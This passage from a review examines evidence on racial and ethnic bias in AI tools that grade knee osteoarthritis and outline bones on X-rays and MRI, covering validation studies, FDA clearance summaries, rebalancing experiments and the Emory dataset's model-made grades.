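Brejnebøl, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for radiographic knee osteoarthritis severity*, tested RBknee on ordinary hospital X-rays. The study included 50 consecutive patients from September and October 2019, with 99 usable knees. The patients stood for the X-ray, but without the fixed knee bend used in the OAI protocol. Two senior radiologists graded the knees, and their consensus grade served as the reference.

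RBknee matched the consensus on 83 of the 99 knees (84%), with a QWK of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.82–0.92). The QWK between the two radiologists was 0.89. Brejnebøl and colleagues conclude that the tool agreed with the consensus as well as the radiologists agreed with each other.

That comparison makes the tool look slightly better than it is because, as in Bangladesh, a consensus is easier to match than an individual reader. The tool's F1 score, averaged over the grades, was 0.67 (0.51–0.81), well below its accuracy, so it must have done much worse on some grades than on others. With 99 knees, though, a rare grade may have had only a few examples.

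The test shows that RBknee can work without a positioning frame, but it provides little evidence about ethnicity. Its fifty patients, all from one Copenhagen hospital, are too few to divide into groups, and the abstract doesn't describe their backgrounds. Radiobotics staff were among the authors.

### Three European hospitals

A larger study tested whether RBknee helps doctors grade osteoarthritis. Its protocol, *AutoRayValid-RBknee*, called for 225 patients, 75 each from hospitals in Copenhagen, Berlin and Rotterdam. Each hospital contributed 70 consecutive patients and five extra patients without osteoarthritis on X-ray. The Copenhagen hospital had also supplied the earlier 50 patients. Radiobotics sponsored the trial, and the European Union funded it.

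Every reader graded all the X-rays twice, at least four weeks apart, once with RBknee's output and once without. Three experienced readers, one from each hospital, supplied the reference grades by majority vote.

*AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the main results for eleven radiologists and orthopaedists. Three of the six junior readers graded more accurately with the tool. Agreement between readers improved from moderate to strong overall, and senior readers using the tool agreed almost perfectly.

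Better agreement between readers doesn't necessarily mean their grades are more accurate, because readers who see the same suggestion tend to give the same grade, even when the suggestion is wrong. According to AuntMinnie's *AI improves evaluations of knee osteoarthritis on x-rays*, the study's grading form already contained RBknee's answers, so a reader could just accept them. RSNA reports automation bias, the habit of following a machine's wrong suggestion, in about a third of the inaccurate grades.

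If RBknee tended to grade one group's grade 3 knees as grade 2, readers who followed it would agree with one another but make the same mistake. Several American insurers require grade 3 or 4 before they pay for a knee replacement, according to RSNA, so the error could prevent those patients from getting the operation.

The radiologist John Carrino, who wrote a commentary on the study, told RSNA that its results across sites and equipment highlight the tool's potential for wider use. The three hospitals X-rayed knees in three different ways, which is a strength of the study. But all three are teaching hospitals in north-western Europe, and the only patient subgroups planned in the protocol were sex and age. Consistent results across equipment don't show that the tool works equally well across a more varied group of patients.

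### Two versions with separate evidence

The European results don't apply directly to American clinics, because Radiobotics supplies different versions of RBknee. In *Performance and change impact analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence tool*, Brejnebøl, Boesen and colleagues (2024) planned a further analysis of the three-hospital X-rays. They list European versions 2.1.0 and 2.2.0, which assign KL grades, and a separate FDA version 1.0.1, which they planned to use to measure joint space.

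| | American clearance | Copenhagen | Three hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 421 OAI volunteers | 50 consecutive patients | 225 patients |
| Knee position | Fixed bend | No fixed bend | Ordinary hospital practice |
| Main comparison | Software against physicians | Software against two radiologists | Readers with and without the software |
| Results by race or ethnicity | None | None | None planned |

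The evidence behind the clearance differs from the three-hospital study in software version, patients and X-ray technique. The clearance covers X-rays taken with a fixed bend, while the three-hospital study excluded patients X-rayed with a positioning device. Grand Challenge's entry, last updated in September 2024, lists only the Copenhagen and three-hospital studies as peer-reviewed evidence of performance. The protocol also cites an earlier test on two large public research datasets.

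None of the tests described here took place in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The OAI sample almost certainly included Black Americans, and the European patients may well have included ethnic minorities, but there are no separate results for these groups. There is no evidence that RBknee grades any of these populations badly, but the tests can't show whether it does.

### A competitor that lists race

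MediAI-OA, the program that Yoon and colleagues tested in South Korea, now has a much more informative clearance summary. The FDA (2026) cleared the program in June. Its Korean manufacturer, CRESCOM, tested it on 1,173 OAI participants from recruitment sites that had supplied no training data. Of these participants, 982 were White, 165 Black, 14 Asian and 12 from other groups.

For KL grade 2 or above, sensitivity was 87.6% and specificity 86.5%, almost the same as RBknee's. CRESCOM gives no results by race, even for the 165 Black participants. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 86.6% to 88.5%, is too narrow. It is about as wide as expected for 4,785 knees from different people, but the test set contained nearly ten graded knees per participant because it included repeat visits. RBknee's wider intervals seem to allow for such repeats.

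The summary helps answer whether the program did worse in Korea than on American knees, which Yoon and colleagues' study left open. The program's success rates on the OAI were 86.5% for grades 0 and 1 combined, 71.7% for grade 2, 75.0% for grade 3 and 90.5% for grade 4. If it had the same rates on the Korean sample's mix of grades, its overall accuracy would be about 83%, which is what Yoon and colleagues measured.

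The errors differed, though. The program missed about 12% of osteoarthritic knees in the OAI and none in Korea, but its false alarm rate was higher in Korea, at about 20% compared with 13.5%. That fits the earlier suspicion that it graded the Korean X-rays higher than the local doctors did. This is only a rough check, because the software may have changed between the two tests and the Korean accuracy could be off by seven points. RBknee's published figures don't allow even a rough check like this.

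CRESCOM's clearance summary describes no performance test on Korean patients. A hospital in Seoul would learn more from those 400 X-rays than from 11,383 American knees, but an American regulator has little reason to ask for a Korean test.

### Turning left knees into right ones

The Copenhagen research group found a bias unrelated to the patient in an approved knee tool. The researchers ran the tool on X-rays and on horizontally flipped copies, in which a left knee looks like a right one and vice versa. Flipping an X-ray doesn't change the disease, so the grade should stay the same, but it changed in 13.6% of a cohort of 8,273 patients. The researchers found no age or sex bias.

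The cohort probably comes from a database that Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues built from six years of X-rays at the same hospital (*Constructing a Clinical Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Database Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2024). It holds 25,778 X-rays from 8,575 patients aged 35 to 79. Lenskjold and colleagues used two commercial tools and two of their own, but their abstract doesn't name the commercial ones. RBknee is the most likely candidate for the left-right test, but this is an inference.

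The researchers trace the inconsistency to the human grades used in training. People may read the two sides of an image differently, and a network trained on their grades can learn to do the same.

The network can amplify a small bias in the readers' grades. Suppose readers see 100 borderline right knees and 100 equally borderline left knees, and assign grade 2 to 60 of the right knees but only 40 of the left ones. If the network can't distinguish the borderline knees in any other way, it learns a 60% probability of grade 2 for a right knee and 40% for a left one. With a cutpoint of 50%, it assigns grade 2 to every borderline right knee and to no borderline left knee. Flipping the image of a borderline knee therefore always changes its grade, although the readers' rates of grade 2 for right and left knees differed by only 20 percentage points.

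Human reading habits are only one possible cause of these changes. An ordinary convolutional network has no built-in rule that mirrored images must get the same grade, so a knee close to a cutpoint could change grade even if the training labels had no bias between left and right. Flipping also reverses any left or right marker on the film, producing a backwards letter that may not appear in the training data. The direction of the changes would help separate these explanations, because a reading habit should consistently raise grades on one side, while random instability should raise and lower them about equally.

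The test does establish that the tool responds to something irrelevant. When the tool grades two images of the same knee differently, at least one grade must be wrong, and differences between patients can't explain the result.

Researchers cannot run such a test for ethnicity, because they cannot change a patient's ethnic group and keep the knee the same. The absence of an age or sex bias does not rule out ethnic bias either, because a tool can treat men and women alike and still misgrade a group with a different pattern of disease. The result does make one cause of ethnic bias more plausible. If readers grade a visible feature too leniently, such as narrowing on the outer side of the joint, a network can copy that error, which would most affect populations where the feature is common.

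A developer can remove the left-right problem by grading each image and its mirror image, then averaging the two outputs. A bias in how readers treat outer-side disease would remain, because it is the same in both images.

Lenskjold and colleagues hope that other countries will use AI tools to build similar databases, so that research depends less on the existing cohorts. The tools saved them about 800 hours of radiologists' time, and people had to check only 16% of the images. But if a tool undergrades outer-side disease, a database in Beijing that used its grades would make that disease look milder than it is. Local radiologists would need to grade a sample first.

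### How much manufacturers disclose

RBknee's summary omits race, as most do. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) examined 692 devices and found that race or ethnicity was reported for about 25 of them (3.6%). Age was missing for 81.6%.

Summaries for newer devices seem to report race or ethnicity more often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found it in 26 of 168 summaries (15.5%) from 2024. The two reviews may not have counted in the same way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Another review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found no assessment of bias for 91.3% of devices. It also cautions that public summaries may omit information that the manufacturer gave the FDA. RBknee's breakdown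 is missing from the public record, but Radiobotics may have submitted more data to the FDA.

Journal articles provide little of the missing information. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 45 studies (8%) gave the racial or ethnic make-up of their patients, and eight of those also gave results for each group. Studies of bones and joints reported subgroup results more often than most (20 of 88), but those subgroups include age and sex. Recent studies were no more likely to report results by race than older ones. Company sponsorship made no clear difference either, so Radiobotics' role in the RBknee studies probably does not explain the missing data.

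### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Walston and colleagues point out that FDA clearance or a European CE mark shows that a product performs adequately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Manufacturers don't have to publish their evidence in a journal.

In the United States, the 510(k) comparison adds little on this point. If an older program was tested only on White and Black Americans, a new program's equivalence to it is not evidence of how the new one performs in other groups. In January 2025 the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance recommending that developers test AI devices on data representative of the intended patients and report performance by subgroup. CRESCOM's 2026 summary lists four FDA guidance documents that the company followed, on substantial equivalence, software documentation, off-the-shelf software and cybersecurity.

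The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and suited to the places where the system will be used. Under the original timetable, this requirement applies to medical devices only from August 2027. It also depends on the declared use, so a company that sells a tool only in Denmark would need data that suit Danish patients, including minorities, but would not have to test the tool for use in Bangladesh.

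Under STANDING Together, a voluntary set of international recommendations published in December 2024, those who compile health datasets should describe who is in them and who is missing, and developers should check performance in groups that a tool might serve badly. CRESCOM's table of participants provides part of this description, but neither CRESCOM nor Radiobotics has published a check of performance by race.

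## Changing the racial mix of the training data

A developer who finds that a model works worse for one racial group can change whose images it learns from. The mix can matter: Pierson and colleagues' pain network explained less of the racial gap in pain after they removed Black participants from its training data. The cheap way to change the mix is to rebalance the images already in hand. The expensive way is to collect images from other patients. (Fine-tuning on a hospital's own X-rays is a different remedy, because it changes the equipment and the readers along with the patients.)

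### Outlining bones in OAI X-rays

Siddiqui, Littlefield and colleagues (2024), in *Fair AI-powered orthopedic image segmentation*, tested rebalancing on 707 knee and 766 hip X-rays from the OAI, one per patient. Their networks performed segmentation, marking which pixels belong to each bone, rather than grading osteoarthritis. Segmentation can help surgeons plan an operation.

The team scored each network by how well its outline overlapped one drawn by a person. The score is called intersection over union (IoU):

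IoU = pixels inside both outlines / pixels inside at least one outline

If the person and the network each mark 100 pixels and 90 of those pixels are the same, 110 pixels lie inside at least one outline, so the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

To compare racial groups, the team treated 1 − IoU as the error and calculated a skewed error ratio:

skewed error ratio = largest group error / smallest group error

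A ratio of 1 means that the network serves all groups equally well.

Siddiqui and colleagues trained networks in four ways. The baseline network used the whole training set. For the balanced network, they discarded images from the larger group to even out the numbers. With stratified batches, they kept every image but balanced the two groups within each batch, the small set of images a network processes each time it adjusts its weights. They also trained a separate network for each group. They used each method with two network designs, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

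| Joint and strategy | ResNet18: White | Black | Ratio | EfficientNet-B0: White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee, baseline | 0.924 | 0.924 | 1.005 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 1.023 |
| Knee, balanced | 0.903 | 0.920 | 1.210 | 0.908 | 0.923 | 1.182 |
| Knee, stratified batches | 0.916 | 0.917 | 1.008 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 1.024 |
| Knee, separate networks | 0.918 | 0.917 | 1.008 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 1.159 |
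| Hip, baseline | 0.876 | 0.867 | 1.070 | 0.869 | 0.862 | 1.051 |
| Hip, balanced | 0.857 | 0.853 | 1.027 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 1.013 |
| Hip, stratified batches | 0.864 | 0.857 | 1.054 | 0.876 | 0.868 | 1.064 |
| Hip, separate networks | 0.854 | 0.851 | 1.019 | 0.861 | 0.851 | 1.076 |

About 37% of the knees and 42% of the hips came from Black patients, more than twice their share of the OAI. The baseline networks therefore already learned from a fairly balanced racial mix, so the results can't show what happens when a training set contains hardly any Black patients.

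### Discarding images created a gap on knees

The baseline ResNet18 network had no racial gap in error on knees. Discarding White patients' images from the training data created a gap, with errors of 0.097 for White patients and 0.080 for Black patients, a ratio of 1.21. The second design gave nearly the same result.

The simplest explanation is that removing a group's images reduced accuracy for that group. If the training set had the same racial mix as the whole sample, it held about 313 White and 182 Black patients' knees, so balancing it meant discarding about 130 White patients' images. Balancing by age had a similar effect. Patients aged 50 or below were the smallest age group, so the team discarded images of older patients, and the IoU then fell by about 0.03 for both older groups and by 0.01 for the youngest.

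Having fewer images can't fully explain the results, though. The separate network for Black patients had only about 182 training knees and still reached 0.917. The team also balanced the knees by sex by discarding images from women, yet the ResNet18 score fell further for men (from 0.924 to 0.902) than for women (from 0.923 to 0.909). Chance or the particular images discarded may have contributed.

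Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that stratified batches were remarkably effective at reducing racial bias on knees, but the ResNet18 baseline had almost no bias to reduce. Its ratio rose from 1.005 to 1.008. They also calculated the ratio with the Dice score, a similar measure that divides twice the shared pixels by the total size of the two outlines. That ratio improved from 1.004 to 1.001, but the change was not statistically significant (P = 0.055).

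### Equal because everyone does worse

The gap on hips was small, and separate ResNet18 networks narrowed it from 0.009 to 0.003. They did this by raising the error 12% for Black patients and 18% for White patients.

With EfficientNet-B0, separate networks widened the gap instead, and the balanced network had the most equal scores. The strategy chosen by its ratio would therefore differ between network designs, even for the same hips.

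The ratio can also get worse when scores improve for both groups. Training EfficientNet-B0 with stratified batches raised the hip score from 0.869 to 0.876 for White patients and from 0.862 to 0.868 for Black patients. The ratio rose from 1.051 to 1.064, so a developer who looked only at the ratio would reject the better network.

Whether the separate hip networks count as fairer depends on what "bias" means. RSNA's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* describes work that defines bias as differences in performance between demographic groups. By that definition, the separate ResNet18 networks are less biased. The article also notes that the word has different clinical and technical meanings and that the field still needs an agreed definition.

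Equal accuracy across racial groups matters in its own right when patients compete for something. If a hospital ranks patients for surgery by a severity score, an error that affects only Black patients can move them down the list, whereas an error that affects everyone equally leaves the order unchanged. Patients don't compete when a surgeon uses a bone outline to plan a hip replacement. A less accurate outline makes the plan for a Black patient worse, even if White patients' outlines also became less accurate.

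A better test for this task is whether the worse-served group improved. Only stratified batches with EfficientNet-B0 pass this test on hips, and no strategy passes it on knees. Siddiqui and colleagues write that small losses in performance may be acceptable if they lead to more equitable health outcomes, but they did not measure health outcomes.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Learning Unbiased Image Segmentation*, Littlefield, Plate and colleagues (2023) used 403 OAI knees, just over half of them from Black patients. Their baseline network scored 0.833 for White patients and 0.834 for Black patients. Stratified batches lowered these scores to 0.768 and 0.767, and the ratio moved from 1.004 to 1.003. They call stratified batching an effective way to reduce racial bias, although it increased the error by 40% in both groups to remove a difference of about 0.001.

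Stratified batches lowered performance far less in the later study, so the large drop in the earlier one may have come from a problem in that training run. Littlefield and colleagues also tried balancing the groups by repeating images from the smaller one, which discards no images. This left the scores almost unchanged, at 0.836 and 0.832.

### How much a hundred test knees can show

Siddiqui and colleagues held back 15% of the images, about 106 knees and 115 hips, for testing. With the same racial mix as the whole sample, only about 39 of the knees and 48 of the hips came from Black patients.

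A few bad outlines can shift averages from so few images. If one of the 48 hips scored 0.44 instead of 0.87, the average for Black patients would drop by 0.009, the entire gap between the racial groups in the ResNet18 baseline. Three or four failures of that size would account for the fall in White patients' knee scores after balancing. The two network designs gave similar results on knees, but both were probably tested on the same images, so the results aren't independent.

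The team's significance tests are inconclusive. For hips, the paper reports a P value of 0.000 for the drop in the ratio from 1.070 to 1.019, but 0.87 for the drop from 1.051 to 1.013. Each trained network gives only one ratio on the test set, and the paper doesn't explain which repeated measurements the significance tests used.

Human annotators also differed in how they outlined bones, with an average IoU between them of 0.873 for knees and 0.830 for hips. Littlefield and colleagues had reported the same knee figure, from three annotators who each outlined the same 20 images.

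The baseline networks matched the human outlines more closely than the annotators matched one another, but this doesn't mean that the networks outline bones better than people do. A network trained on several people's drawings tends to average out their individual habits. Siddiqui and colleagues also revised the drawing instructions after first checking agreement between annotators, which may have made later drawings more consistent.

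On hips, the disagreement between annotators (1 − 0.830 = 0.17) was almost 20 times the racial gap. Averaging largely cancels out random differences between annotators, but it would not remove a consistent one. If the edge of the bone were harder to see in one group, annotators might draw it less accurately there, and the network would appear to perform worse on that group.

IoU is also a poor measure of errors in the joint space, the part of the knee that matters most in osteoarthritis. Suppose the thigh bone fills a rectangle 400 pixels wide and 300 pixels high, and a network draws its lower edge 5 pixels too low. The outline then includes 2,000 extra pixels, and the IoU is 120,000/122,000, or 0.98. But if each pixel is 0.2 millimetres high, the gap between the bones looks 1 millimetre narrower than it is, and a healthy gap is only a few millimetres wide. Two racial groups could therefore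 have equal IoU scores while the network misjudged joint space narrowing in one of them.

### Rebalancing in MRI studies

Cropping gave a better result in heart MRI, where Lee (2025) reports that it improved the outlines for both racial groups and reduced the gap between them. Adding oversampling, which uses images from the smaller group more often, reduced the gap further. Part of the gap therefore seems to have come from something in the images outside the heart, which rebalancing alone would not have removed. King's College London's *Study shows how to mitigate racial bias in AI* (2026), a news article about the research, reports that understanding the causes of a bias could help reduce it.

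Training on equal numbers of patients from each group helps only if unequal numbers caused the performance gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) trained a network to outline tumours on breast MRI, using 349 women from each of three age groups. The average Dice score was still 0.730 for the youngest women and 0.770 for the oldest, so unequal numbers did not cause that gap. Giving every age group the same number of easy and hard cases as well only reduced the gap from 0.040 to 0.036. Tumours in the youngest group were larger on average and varied more in size, so the same number of examples covered less of the variety.

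Osteoarthritis on the outer side of the knee could pose a similar problem. If a racial group has several patterns of disease, training data with equal numbers of patients from each racial group may still include too few examples of each pattern.

Research on fairness in knee MRI has focused on groupings other than race. *MeniMV* (2025), a benchmark for grading meniscus injuries, compares model error by sex and age. On a four-level scale, the best model's mean absolute error was 0.53 for men and 0.49 for women, and ranged from 0.50 to 0.56 across age groups. *MeniMV* suggests that reweighting could narrow these gaps but doesn't test it.

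Small groups are the hardest case for all of these methods. In Siddiqui and colleagues' study, about 67 of the training knees came from patients aged 50 or below. A separate ResNet18 network trained on those knees scored 0.824, compared with 0.923 for the baseline network. The OAI has only about 100 participants who are neither Black nor White, so a network trained on them alone would probably fail in the same way, and repeating their images would not add new anatomy.

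### Half a million X-rays from Atlanta

The Emory dataset is one of the largest attempts to fill this gap with new patients. Price and colleagues collected 503,261 knee X-rays taken from 2002 to 2021 at an academic hospital, an urban hospital and two community hospitals. The images come from emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics, and some show knees before or after surgery.

*Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* reports that the Emory dataset includes 33,503 Black and 2,893 Asian patients, while the OAI has 919 non-Caucasian participants in total. But Emory's "Asian" category doesn't separate people of Chinese, Indian or Korean descent, and only 3% of the patients are recorded as Hispanic.

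Race is unknown for 10.5% of patients, so any comparison between racial groups would exclude them. These patients may differ systematically from the rest. Among patients with knee osteoarthritis, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues found that 6.8% of those with unknown race later had a knee replaced, compared with 17.2% of the others, although the hospitals had followed the patients with unknown race for less than half as long. Price and colleagues describe race as self-reported, but Alkhatatbeh and colleagues found nothing in the data files showing how the hospitals recorded it.

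Unlike the OAI's volunteers, these people had an X-ray because a doctor ordered one. If Black patients tend to reach an orthopaedic clinic later in the disease than White patients, the two groups will differ in severity for reasons unrelated to the images. A comparison between them would need to account for the grade, and the Emory grades came from another AI model.

### Grades from a model trained on MOST

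Gu, Li and colleagues developed the grading model at Duke University and described it in *Knee arthritis severity measurement using deep learning* (2022). One network estimates the probability of each KL grade. A second outlines the bones, and software measures the gap between them. The model then combines the probabilities with the gap to produce a grade.

The model was trained on 13,404 MOST knees. Price and colleagues cite its 75.9% accuracy on other MOST participants, but its accuracy on 5,028 OAI knees was 64.5%. Part of this drop reflects a different mix of grades, because the average success rate per grade fell less, from 73.1% to 68.6%. Even so, 75.9% is probably too high for Emory, where patients and X-ray methods vary far more than in either cohort.

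The model also seems to have learned the grading habits of the MOST readers. On 110 MOST X-rays, its QWK was 0.896 with the MOST grades but only 0.763 with those of five Duke radiologists. The Duke radiologists agreed with the MOST grades (0.759) about as much as they agreed with one another (0.748).

The most relevant evidence for Emory comes from a test on 200 X-rays of Duke's own patients. The model's average QWK with three radiologists was 0.807, compared with 0.837 between the radiologists, so it can do fairly well on hospital X-rays. Gu and colleagues give no results by race, and they warn that a model trained only on MOST's standardised images may not generalise to all other X-rays.

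Price and colleagues at Emory only looked informally at several hundred graded images and thought the model performed well. This could reveal outright failure, but it would easily miss a model that misgrades 10% more knees in one racial group than in another.

### Why an audit against these grades would fail

Suppose a hospital tests whether a new model detects osteoarthritis equally well in two groups of patients, using the Emory grades as the truth. Each group has 100 knees with the disease and 100 without. The Duke model, which supplied the grades, detected 90 of the diseased knees in group A but only 70 in group B, and it had no false positives.

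| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased knees that the Duke model really found | 90% | 70% |
| Diseased knees that an exact copy of it appears to find | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms that the copy appears to raise | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms that a flawless model appears to raise | 9% | 23% |

The copy gets perfect scores because the audit checks it against labels that contain the same errors. A flawless model looks biased because it correctly identifies the diseased knees that the Duke model missed, and the audit counts these as false alarms. There are 30 of them among the 130 supposedly healthy knees in group B, but only 10 among 110 in group A. A hospital that chose between the two models on this evidence would pick the copy, which misses more disease in group B.

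Adding more patients from group B would not help, because the Duke model would grade them too. The audit's result would be just as wrong, but with a narrower confidence interval.

Parikh and colleagues measured this effect in breast MRI, where each scan had one tumour outline from an expert and another from an existing network. Their own network's scores for the youngest and oldest women differed by 0.040 when measured against the experts' outlines and by 0.056 when measured against the machine-made ones. The flawed labels exaggerated the bias here, but they could also hide it if the new network made the same mistakes as the existing one.

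When Parikh and colleagues trained a model on the machine's outlines and tested it against the experts' outlines, the gap grew to 0.066. A developer who trained a grading model on the Emory grades would run the same risk, because the images would be more diverse than the OAI's but the grades would still follow what a model had learned from MOST.

The problem also affects research on the patients. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues identified a mostly Black group with severe pain but only moderate damage. If the Duke model undergrades Black patients' knees, some people in that group have worse damage than recorded. The study lists the automated grades among its strengths and doesn't include errors in them among its limitations.

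### Pain scores and a sample for radiologists

The pain scores don't depend on the Duke model. Emory staff recorded them on a scale from 0 to 10, and knee pain averaged 4.7 among Black patients and 3.6 among White patients, even though the Black patients were about four years younger. Staff sometimes noted which knee hurt. Researchers could therefore run Pierson and colleagues' network on these X-rays and test whether it still explains more of the racial gap in pain than KL grades do. Radiologists would have to supply the KL grades for the comparison to be fair.

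The scores are cruder than the OAI's questionnaire. About three-quarters of pain entries have no location, and Price and colleagues did not count vague locations such as "lower extremity" as knee pain. A single number also doesn't show whether pain is constant or comes and goes. A new network trained on these scores could still use race as a shortcut.

Radiologists would need to grade only a small part of the half a million X-rays to test a grading model by race. If a model's true accuracy were 70% in one group and 65% in another, a sample of about 1,400 knees per group, each from a different patient, would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. Testing Black, White and Asian patients would therefore take about 4,200 knees, roughly three times as many as three radiologists graded for the study in Bangladesh. Emory has enough Asian patients for such a sample if about half of them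 have a suitable frontal X-ray of a knee that has not been replaced.
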